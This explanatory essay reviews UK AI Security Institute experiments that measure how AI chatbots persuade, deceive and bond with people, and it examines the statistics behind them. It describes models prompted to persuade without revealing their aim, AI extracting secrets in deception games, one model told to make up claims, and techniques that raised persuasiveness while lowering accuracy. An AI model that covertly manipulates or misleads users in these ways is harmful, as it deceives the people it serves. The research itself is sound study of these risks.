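# What large human trials of AI persuasion and reliance can say about society

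## The institute's studies and the question they raise

The AI Security Institute is a research body inside the British government that tests advanced AI models and studies the risks they pose. Most of its work concerns the models, but it also runs experiments on people. Participants, often thousands at a time, talk with a chatbot that tries to persuade, advise or trick them, or to keep them company. Researchers then measure any changes in their opinions, feelings or behaviour.

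The government launched the body on 2 November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it made an earlier team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, permanent and would test new types of AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave its mission as minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. Under the terms in that paper, the institute is not a regulator, does not decide whether a company may release a model, and does not certify any system as safe. The paper already listed manipulation and persuasion among the "societal impacts" to evaluate, along with effects on democracy and on trust in institutions. The department also expected some of that evaluation to happen after release, using data on how people use AI and on what goes wrong.

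On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government said the new name reflected a focus on weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) assigned bias and freedom of speech to other programmes in the department. Neither text mentions persuasion, but the institute continued to study it. In July 2026 the government broke up the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office (*Machinery of Government changes*, Cabinet Office, 2026).

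Model testing still takes up most of the institute's effort. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems, including their skill at cyber-attacks, knowledge of biology and ability to copy themselves. Much of this work depends on companies sharing models before release, which no law requires. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, recount how the White House asked American companies in September 2026 to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days. Experiments on people are less likely to be interrupted this way, since researchers can run them with models that are already public. They are also a small part of the institute's output. Five of the nearly 100 posts in its *Updates on AISI's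 work* from February 2024 to October 2026 are labelled "Human Influence".

### Two teams that study people

Human Influence is the first of two AI Security Institute teams that study people. The institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, describes the team's method as mainly "lab-based human user studies", which measure the effect of AI on individuals. Anna Gausen, a researcher on the team, divides the subject into three capabilities in the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (2025). Deception means deliberately misinforming a user, persuasion means directly convincing someone to believe or do something, and relationship-seeking means producing outputs that encourage the user to treat the AI as a social partner. The three often occur together, as when a chatbot builds rapport and then uses it to persuade.

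Gausen also explains why the team pays to recruit people when cheaper methods exist. Researchers can check whether a model refuses a manipulative request, or let it talk with a simulated user and look for persuasive arguments in the transcript. But whether an argument works depends on who reads it, what that person already thought, how long the exchange lasts and where it takes place. A transcript leaves out most of this information. Gausen calls randomised trials the gold standard for studying effects on human behaviour and psychology.

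The newer Societal Resilience team, added in 2025, starts with AI already in use in schools, banks and power grids. The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* lists the team's four priorities as critical overreliance (dependence on AI for decisions such as running an energy grid), emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and instability in the financial system. The team's plans include systems for monitoring how these risks develop as adoption spreads. The institute therefore has one team that measures effects on individuals under controlled conditions and another that is supposed to monitor society. The results with the largest samples come from the controlled studies.

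### How a randomised trial works

A randomised trial assigns a treatment by chance. Suppose researchers randomly split 200 people into two equal groups. The first group talks with a chatbot that argues for a larger bus subsidy. The second, the control group, talks with a chatbot about gardening. Afterwards everyone rates the statement "the government should spend more on buses" from 0 (disagree completely) to 100 (agree completely). The first group averages 56 and the control group averages 50. The 6-point difference is the average effect of the treatment, which is called the persuasive effect when the treatment is a conversation with a persuasive AI.

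The researchers can credit those 6 points to the argument because they assign people to the two conversations by drawing lots. If people chose their own chatbot, those who already liked buses might pick the conversation about buses. Drawing lots puts about the same number of bus passengers in each group, and about the same number of stubborn people. Ten minutes with any chatbot might also put people in an agreeable mood, so the other group spends ten minutes chatting with one about gardening.

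"About the same number" leaves room for luck, though, and a confidence interval puts a size on it. For two groups of *n* people each, whose ratings have a standard deviation *s* (a measure of how widely they spread), the usual 95% interval reaches this far on either side of the estimate:

1.96 × *s* × √(2/*n*)

With a spread of 25 points and 100 people per group, the formula gives 6.9 points. The interval runs from −0.9 to 12.9, so researchers cannot rule out that the chatbot had no effect. With 10,000 people per group, the formula gives 0.7 and the interval runs from 5.3 to 6.7. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95 in every 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. A hundred times as many participants make the estimate ten times as precise, which is the main reason for recruiting thousands of people. That precision matters when the effects are small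 or when researchers want to compare many models.

An average is weak evidence about any one person. An average shift of 6 points could mean that everybody moved by 6, or that one person in five moved by 30 and the rest didn't move.

Precision is also of little use if the researchers choose what to report after seeing the data. If a chatbot affects none of 20 unrelated outcomes, a team that tests them all at the usual 5% threshold still has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent effect. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers publicly file their planned outcomes, sample size and analysis before they collect the data, so that readers can compare the plan with the paper. Conventions for trials of AI are still developing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes standards for trials that measure how AI systems affect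 human performance.

A large sample reduces random error, but it can still be unrepresentative because of who signed up. Suppose all 20,000 participants in the larger bus trial come from an online panel whose members enjoy trying new technology. Such people make up 30% of adults, and the chatbot moves them by 6 points and everyone else by 2. The average effect for all adults is then 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.2 points, which is outside the trial's interval of 5.3 to 6.7. Recruiting another 20,000 people from the same panel would narrow the interval further around 6.

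### What the institute has run

The table lists the AI Security Institute's main studies of people. The numbers for the three experiments are the rounded figures from Gausen's talk. The last row is a June 2026 study in which the institute asked people how they would find out whether they were talking to an AI.

| Subject | Sample | Duration | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, in games where one player tries to learn another's secret | about 16,000 | rounds of a chat game | whether players give the secret away |
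| Persuasion by conversational AI | about 77,000 | one conversation | agreement with the view the AI argued for |
| Relationship-seeking AI (models that behave as if they wanted a personal bond) | about 3,500 | about a month | enjoyment of the AI, desire for its company, attachment, wellbeing |
| Opinions on human-like chatbots | over 1,000 | one survey | views on whether AI should express emotions or disclose that it is not human |
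| Recognising an AI | 784, from 49 countries | one task | the questions people would ask |

The AI Security Institute's 2026 *Research Assistant* job advert mentions a large-scale study of how people use and follow personal advice from chatbots. In September 2025, the institute also published findings from a large study of people who use AI to find political information.

The three experiments had 96,500 participants in total, the "nearly 100,000" in Gausen's talk, and four in five of them took part in the persuasion study. Participants in that study had some of the shortest contact with AI. The relationship study had about a twentieth as many participants but followed them for a month. The studies in the last two rows of the table record what people think or would do, and they cannot show an effect of AI because they did not assign participants to different conditions.

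In the version of the deception game that the institute's agenda describes, a "detective" chats with a "target" and tries to work out the target's gender. The target has instructions either to be honest or to lie. Humans and AI systems can play either part, and the designers made the chatbot as human-like as they could. In the games that Gausen reports, the human players also had an incentive to withhold information if they thought their partner was an AI. The AI systems were still better than humans at getting secrets out of people.

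A result like that matters for security, whatever it implies about society. Gausen describes influence over a person as a weak link in other dangers, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), where one employee giving away a password may be enough. The institute therefore has good reason to test how much a model can influence someone under favourable conditions. For security, it matters little how many people ever use such a model or whether the effect lasts. But it becomes a problem when readers treat the same results as a measurement of what AI is doing to the country.

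### Three readings of one result

A newspaper might report the result of the large bus trial under the headline "Chatbot raises support for bus subsidy by 6 points." This could mean that the model, with these instructions, can produce arguments that change people's views. It could also mean that people who signed up for a paid study and were randomly assigned this conversation were, on average, 6 points more favourable than they would have been after a chat about gardening. Or it could be a claim about society, that public support for the subsidy is now 6 points higher because the chatbot exists.

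Suppose that in ordinary life one adult in fifty ever discusses buses with this chatbot, and that each of them moves by 6 points while no one else moves. Average support in the country rises by 6 ÷ 50, or 0.12 points, which is too little for an ordinary opinion poll to detect. The headline is still true of the model, but it overstates the effect on society by a factor of fifty, even if the trial has no flaws.

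A trial's average result can also lead us to underestimate the effect on society. The one adult in fifty might include the officials who draft the transport budget. The subsidy could then grow while public opinion stayed the same, and an average over 20,000 participants would not show this. So a small effect in a trial does not prove that society is safe from the thing the trial studied.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that its evaluations do not capture every factor behind real-world impact, and that readers should not take the report as a forecast. The institute's research agenda says that AI has the potential to erode individual autonomy and, "if applied at scale", to manipulate large groups of people and cause social instability. The trials provide evidence about individuals, but a trial that ends with a rating on a screen does not observe any of what would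 have to happen for changes in individuals to change a society.

One way to judge whether a society has changed is by human influence, the degree to which what its institutions do depends on what people want and decide. (In the team's name, the same words mean the influence that AI has on humans.) This is a better measure than average opinion, which the example of the budget officials suggests is too narrow. Human influence could shrink because chatbots shape what people want, because people stop deciding things for themselves, or because institutions come to need people less. Some researchers fear a slow loss of this kind, which they call gradual disempowerment.

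The question is how much, if anything, we can learn from the institute's trials about human influence in this sense. To draw conclusions about it from a 6-point difference, we would need to know what the rating measures, whether people act on it, and how many people have such conversations when no researcher assigns them. We would also need to know what the individual changes add up to when rival messages are circulating, how long those changes last, and whether any parliament, company or ministry acts differently as a result.

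## Persuasive capability: what an assigned conversation measures

The AI Security Institute's persuasion study is its largest trial involving people, but its main purpose was to find out what makes an AI model persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the study's three experiments in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. They tested 19 language models on 707 political positions and varied the models' size, training, instructions and knowledge of the user. They released a preprint of their paper, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in July 2025, and *Science* published it that December.

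### From the first rating to the last

The participants were UK adults who take paid surveys on Prolific, an online recruitment platform. They first wrote a few sentences about what they would change in the world, and a language model screened out people whose answers made no sense. Each remaining participant received a randomly chosen policy, for example that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They answered three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100: whether they supported it, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the "bad idea" rating and averaged the three.

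The researchers then randomly assigned each person a type of conversation. Most people talked to a model that was instructed to persuade them to support the policy, or to support it more strongly if they already agreed, without revealing that aim. People in the control group mostly chatted with a model about topics such as cats, office work or Android phones. Anyone could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the persuasive conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Participants then rated the policy again and read a debrief explaining that the study was about political persuasion by AI.

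### 76,977 participations, 42,357 people

The study is known for its sample of 76,977, whom Hackenburg and colleagues call "participants" in both the July preprint and the *Science* abstract. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) call them "UK adults" in the press release, *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*. According to the methods section of the accepted manuscript, however, the number is the sum of three samples: 29,560 people in the experiment that began in December, 27,605 in March and 19,812 in April. Many people took part more than once, and Hackenburg and colleagues count 42,357 different individuals based on Prolific account numbers. About 34,600 of the 76,977 participations therefore came from someone who had already been in an earlier experiment. Gausen's figure of about 77,000 people for this study appears to be the same sum.

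The overlap does not bias the comparisons within an experiment, because returning participants were randomly assigned again each time. But the study sampled fewer people than its headline number, and the returning participants had already read a debrief about AI persuasion. They may have been warier the second time, or more willing to give the answers the researchers seemed to want.

### What the persuasive effect estimates

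Let *Y*(*m*) be the rating that a person would give after being assigned a conversation with model *m*, and *Y*(0) the rating that the same person would give after the control chat. The persuasive effect of the model is:

effect(*m*) = average of *Y*(*m*) − average of *Y*(0)

The researchers estimate the two averages from different groups of people and adjust for everyone's initial ratings to make the result more precise. The persuasive effect averaged about 9.4 points.

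The 9.4 points are the average effect of assigning paid participants to a conversation with a model instructed to persuade them, rather than to a chat about something else. The average includes people who left after typing two short replies, so it is not the effect of hearing the whole argument. It also does not measure how the same model changes opinions when a user simply asks it to explain carbon taxes. The researchers measured this effect just after the conversation. When they contacted participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

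The researchers balanced the 707 positions politically, so the models pushed some participants towards liberal policies and others towards conservative ones. The figure therefore doesn't measure a shift to the left or the right. If all these conversations had taken place in one country on one day, much of the movement might have cancelled out in a measure of how left-wing the public was.

Comparing two models is simpler. The control group's average appears in both effects and drops out when we subtract one from the other:

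effect(*m*₁) − effect(*m*₂) = average of *Y*(*m*₁) − average of *Y*(*m*₂)

Both models are tested on much the same mix of people and policies, so unusual participants can distort this comparison only if they respond unusually to one model and not the other. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly expect the relative sizes of their effects to hold elsewhere, even if the absolute sizes do not, because earlier research found that effects in online panels correlate strongly with effects in nationally representative samples.

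### What made the models more persuasive

The table lists the main comparisons by Hackenburg and colleagues.

| What the researchers changed | Change in persuasive effect, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | +2.94 (1.45 to 4.43) |
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message from it | +3.60 (2.55 to 4.65) |
| Ten times as much computation in training | +1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) |
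| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 (2.91 to 4.09) |
| A reward model choosing the replies of open models | +2.32 (1.89 to 2.75) |
| A reward model choosing the replies of commercial models | +0.63 (0.21 to 1.05) |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | +2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | +0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |

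Conversations worked better than written messages, though the messages had effects of 6.1 points (GPT-4o) and 6.9 points (GPT-4.5). A few paragraphs of text could achieve most of what a conversation did. The paper describes the conversations as 41% more persuasive for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, although its printed figures for GPT-4o work out at 48%. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interaction was not clearly more persuasive than a generic message, but its studies were smaller, and a small study can easily miss a difference of three points.

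The figure for computation is the slope of a line through the results for all the models, on which a hundredfold increase in computation would add 3.2 points. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, had an effect of 1.2 points, while the March 2025 version of GPT-4o reached 11.8. The two versions of GPT-4o differed by more than 3.2 points, although they are probably the same size. OpenAI gave them different later training, the details of which are not public. Among commercial models alone, size was not reliably related to persuasiveness, perhaps because each company trains its models differently.

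The researchers themselves also tried to train models for persuasion. In one method, they continued training the open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the December experiment, so that the models would imitate what had worked. This added 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

A reward model, a second AI model that scores possible replies, did better. The researchers took 56,283 conversations from the December experiment, cut them off at various points, and trained a version of GPT-4o to predict from each fragment how persuasive the whole conversation would be. In the later experiments, each time a participant sent a message, the chatbot drafted 12 replies (20 in April). The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. The chatbot itself was not trained in this process, so the whole gain came from selecting among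 its replies.

Selection raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from 5.9 points to 9.0, the 51% increase reported in the paper's abstract. This matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on commercial models. But their reward model was a version of GPT-4o that they trained through OpenAI's service, so they did not show that a small model can be this persuasive without a large one choosing among its drafts. Commercial models gained less from the reward model, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

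Instructions mattered about as much as the reward model did. A plain prompt to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.3 points. The "information" prompt, which told the model to lead with facts, studies and expert opinions that the user was unlikely to know, had an effect of 10.6 points, or 27% more. Two techniques from human campaigning had smaller effects than the plain prompt: deep canvassing (drawing out the other person's views before arguing) by 1.5 points, and moral reframing (tying a policy to the listener's values) by 0.8. These results are for AI models imitating the techniques, and the researchers point out that people may find an AI's empathy less convincing than a human's.

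### Claim density and accuracy

To explain why the information prompt worked, the researchers measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in each conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts correlated well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages (r = 0.87). In the April experiment, models made 21.8 claims per conversation with the information prompt, compared with 4.3 with the plain prompt and 2.1 with moral reframing. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that claim density accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all their conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

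They call this a key mechanism, and it fits earlier research on how people persuade each other. But the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the prompts' effects. The prompts were assigned at random, but they changed more than the number of claims. The information prompt also told models to use analogies and correct common misconceptions, and either might have helped. In the April data, a prompt that stressed what other people in the community believe produced 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as the plain prompt, yet it was 0.9 points less persuasive. In the same experiment, the 17.5 extra claims under the information prompt should have added about 5.2 points at 0.30 points each, but the actual gain was 2.8. The content of the claims must matter as well as their number, and extra claims may add less once there are many of them.

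The claims were often wrong. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and 81% of them scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. Several of the changes that increased persuasion reduced this share:

- With the information prompt, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.
- For GPT-4.5 the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.
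- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 version.
- The reward model cost the open models 2.2 percentage points of accuracy.

Imitating successful conversations did the opposite. It made the open models 4.9 points more accurate and no more persuasive.

These ratings also came from an AI. They agreed well with the fact-checkers' ratings (r = 0.84), but that check used only messages from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The agreement may be worse for GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o, where the accuracy problem was most serious.

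This does not show that false claims persuade better than true ones. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model making more and more claims may run out of reliable facts and use weaker material. The researchers tested whether false claims persuade better by telling one large open model to make things up whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. The model was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test had little chance of detecting an advantage for lying. They also found that, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive.

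Finally, the researchers estimated what happens when someone combines the most persuasive model, training and instructions. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effect, and found that the actual effect in those conversations was 15.9 points. The AI made 22.5 claims per conversation in this group, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% on average. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one. The 15.9 points are an estimate of what a determined campaigner could achieve with the technology of early 2025, but a poor guide to ordinary chatbot use, where few people set out to maximise persuasion.

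### Differences that come from people

Every row of the table above compares one way of building or using an AI with another. Other results in the study depend on who took part. Among participants who initially disagreed with the policy, the average effect was 15.2 points instead of 9.4. The study did not randomly assign initial opinions, and someone who starts at 20 has more room to move up the scale than someone at 80. The same models would therefore have scored lower in a sample with more supporters, without being any less capable.

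How much personalisation helps depends on both the AI and the people it talks to. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial rating and reasons, and in later experiments also details such as age, education and party. The gain was under one point for every method they tried. Tailoring a message helps only if different people respond to different arguments, so the researchers take the small gain as a sign that people respond in broadly similar ways. But a chatbot without a profile can still adapt to what the person types, so the experiments compared some tailoring with more of it and may understate how much personalisation matters.

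People's beliefs about a chatbot also affect how much it persuades them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about a misconception they held on economic policy. Some of them first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their party. This warning reduced the conversation's effect on misconceptions by 28% but did not eliminate it. A trial without such warnings may therefore overstate how persuasive a model would be in a country where politicians regularly accuse chatbots of bias.

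Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their participants do not represent the UK population. When they reweighted the sample to match the census on age, sex and education, their main results barely changed. But the census does not record interest in politics or new technology, so this reweighting cannot correct for either.

### Ranking models by how far they move people

A trial of this kind can also serve as a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI models. The clearest example is *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested seven commercial models on 19,145 participants from Prolific. It used two American policies: raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, and letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The main outcome was the share of participants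 on a given side of the issue, derived from a five-point scale. A person who moves from neutral to mild support counts as a full switch on this measure, so the results are not comparable with points on a 0–100 scale.

In their November 2025 experiment, the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view. The table shows the average shift towards the chatbot's side, in percentage points.

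| Model | Overall | Arguing for the policy | Arguing against the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 16.9 | 7.9 |

Each participant was randomly assigned a model, so differences within a column of the table can be attributed to the models. The top and bottom of the ranking are more certain than the middle. On the minimum wage, Claude shifted 16.7% of participants and Grok 10.7%, each with a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so their intervals do not overlap. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 were too close to separate. A Claude model also ranked first on both policies in an August experiment with mostly older models.

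Differences across a row of the table reflect both how well the model argued and how easily the participants were persuaded. All four models did much better when they argued for the policies, which is the more liberal side. They may have been better at making liberal arguments, or the conservatives on Prolific may have been easier to persuade. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because participants' existing opinions determined which side the chatbot took.

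The benchmark also tested the information prompt that had worked well in the British experiments. Chen and colleagues copied it word for word in August and found no overall advantage over a plain prompt, then or in November. In November it raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. When they analysed the conversations, they found that using sources and numbers was not linked to how much people changed their minds. Suggesting a concrete action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest link, although a chatbot may be more likely to suggest one to somebody it is already persuading. The information prompt's advantage therefore depends on the model, and a newer model can reverse it.

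Chen and colleagues also compared the chatbots with campaign advertisements. In August, some participants watched a video of 30 to 60 seconds in favour of the tuition policy, which raised support by 13.5 percentage points. The chatbots raised it by 20.3. For the minimum wage, participants saw a blank page instead of the video because of a technical fault, so the researchers took the effect of a similar advertisement from an earlier trial and adjusted it for differences between the samples. The adjusted estimate was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. Only the tuition result is a randomised comparison, and even there the chatbot had far more time with participants. A typical conversation lasted seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote 614 words. Viewers can't get answers to their objections from an advertisement, so part of the chatbots' advantage may come from conversation itself,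 which human persuaders can also use.

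## Relative capability: AI against expert human persuaders

Comparing AI with a person in the same chat window is fairer than comparing it with an advertisement. The first such comparisons found little difference. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants, and found an average difference close to zero (0.02 standard deviations). But seven of the 12 compared single written messages, mostly from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In *This House Debates AI*, a later model, Llama 3.1 405B, won 51.2% of 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters. Raters decided who had won, and a rater can award a debate to the better speaker without changing their own mind.

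AI did better than humans in conversations meant to change someone's answer. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid human persuaders a bonus for getting a quiz taker to choose an assigned answer. Quiz takers chose that answer 67.5% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time with a human. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a wider gap on a set of reasoning questions, where AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The human persuaders in both experiments were ordinary participants who had not been selected for their skill.

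Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) looked for the best human persuaders they could get for *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. The AI Security Institute supported the work, and several of the researchers belong to it. The team released the paper in June 2026 and revised it in November under a narrower title, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Its four experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three measured opinions, and the fourth measured donations to charity.

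### Matching people with persuaders live

Participants came from Prolific and could take part several times. They first rated their agreement with one of ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. On arrival, a web application randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control chat with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders had to be online at the same time as participants, so the researchers ran the experiment for four hours each day. The two sides took turns writing, and the participant could leave after the second turn. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Participants then rated the policy again. Nobody told them whether they had been talking to a person.

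This design gave both kinds of persuader the same mix of people, the same policies and the same chat window. But participants assigned to a human were less likely to get a partner, because a human persuader had to be available, and in the first two studies fewer people dropped out of the AI conversations. If the people who stayed with the AI were the easiest to persuade, its measured lead would be too large. The researchers recalculated the result under the worst case, and AI was still more persuasive.

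The AI persuaders were six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All used the information prompt that had worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study.

### Four groups of human persuaders

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect, in points | AI's lead, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | none | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
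| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The random laypeople were Prolific workers, and the best tenth of them earned a £10 bonus. The selected laypeople came from a tournament in which 1,154 Prolific workers competed over three weeks and four rounds. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to the main study. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also voted on which ten policies to use, and every other group had to argue for the same ten. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held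 about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

All groups except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The selected laypeople and the debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which grew with their effectiveness relative to AI and averaged about £8.

Adding AI's lead over each group to that group's own effect gives AI an effect of about 12.9 points. Random laypeople had a little over a third of that effect, and elite debaters had nearly two thirds. The canvassers did no better than the laypeople from the tournament, despite far more experience and nearly six times the pay. Skill at raising money may not carry over to arguing about pensions in a chat window, so this result is weak evidence about how AI would compare with canvassers at their own work.

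Averages can hide a few exceptional people, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each persuader in the first two studies. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, 4.0 below AI's average in those studies. However, a debater had only about 18 conversations in the first study. With so little data, the statistical model pulls individual estimates towards the group's average, which makes outliers hard to find. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than AI's, compared with about 16 expected by chance if every persuader had been exactly as good as AI.

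AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was 8.7 points among people fairly opposed to the policy at the start (the 25th percentile of initial agreement) and 3.7 points among people fairly favourable to it (the 75th percentile). The lead was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points).

### Coaching the debaters, then slowing the AI

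In the second study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap by changing conditions for both the debaters and the AI. They first gave 43 returning debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could chat with it, read its instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point.

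After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so coaching may have had no effect on persuasion. AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. The starting figure is 6.0 rather than 4.6 because it compares the debaters only with the AI conversations in their own study. The gap narrowed by more than the debaters improved, presumably because AI did slightly worse the second time. The second study had no uncoached debaters, so even the small gain could come from practice or from which debaters chose to return.

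Slowing the AI had a much clearer effect. In the first study, debaters had written 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each. AI had written 294 words and answered in under a second. The researchers now added a constrained AI with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds. The delay was easy to impose, but the models did not keep reliably to a word limit, so the researchers set a new target for each model every day:

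target for today = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

*E* is the target average length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. To reach a target of 51, it must average (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words in the rest.

Under these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The ordinary AI in the same study beat the constrained one by 4.2 points. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the limits caused the drop. This result also rules out some explanations of AI's success. If the models had won through better judgement about what to say to whom, some of that advantage should have remained in short messages.

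### Is it the number of claims?

The researchers attribute AI's advantage to fitting more claims into a conversation. The ordinary AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the constrained AI made about 12. Participants' ratings of their partner fit this account. When the AI was constrained, ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by 6 or 7. The constrained AI also seemed more human to participants.

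The researchers then compared 13 conditions, some with human persuaders and some with AI. The average number of claims in a condition accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The fit used the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 3 claims to 6 predicts the same change in persuasive effect as going from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims in each conversation, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and humans.

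These results don't prove that adding claims would make a given persuader more effective. The 13 conditions also differed in many other ways, including message length and the persuaders' expertise and preparation time. Better-informed persuaders probably make more claims and also choose better arguments. Averaging over about a thousand conversations removes most of the noise between individuals, so a correlation between averages will look much stronger than one between individual conversations. The adjustment for claims also has a problem, because curious participants may draw out more claims and be more willing to change their minds.

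The speed limit was a proper experiment, but it changed several things at once. It reduced the number of words, claims and explanations, and made people wait a minute and a half for each reply. The number of claims also doesn't easily explain why the constrained AI only tied with the debaters. An increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that the coached debaters made about 4.6 claims per conversation. The constrained AI made more than twice as many and did no better. The debaters were more persuasive per claim, so something other than the number of claims helped them.

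*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports experiments on some of these factors. Americans who believed a conspiracy theory talked with an AI that argued against it, and the researchers changed one feature at a time. Neither halving the length of the AI's replies nor telling participants in advance that it would try to change their minds clearly weakened the AI's effect on their beliefs. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument.

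That suggests content matters more than length. But the instruction removed reasoning along with facts, so the result doesn't show whether the number of facts matters. Each group had only about 130 people, and the researchers had chosen the sample size to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed a smaller loss from shorter replies. Facts may also matter more for belief in a conspiracy theory, which evidence can contradict, than for opinions on the future of the monarchy.

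Tone may also matter. Liu and colleagues found that Claude expressed more conviction than its human rivals, and suggest that this helped. The best-supported explanation for AI's lead over the debaters is that it can write a lot quickly, and the claims it makes are plausibly part of the explanation too.

### Could replace, or has replaced

AI's persuasive effect of 12.9 points is hard to interpret alone, because paid participants may be unusually willing to move a slider after a long chat with anybody. The human groups help show how willing they are, since an untrained stranger paid £12 an hour moved them by 4.7 points. Whatever makes these participants easy to persuade applies to both the human and AI conversations, and AI still had the larger effect.

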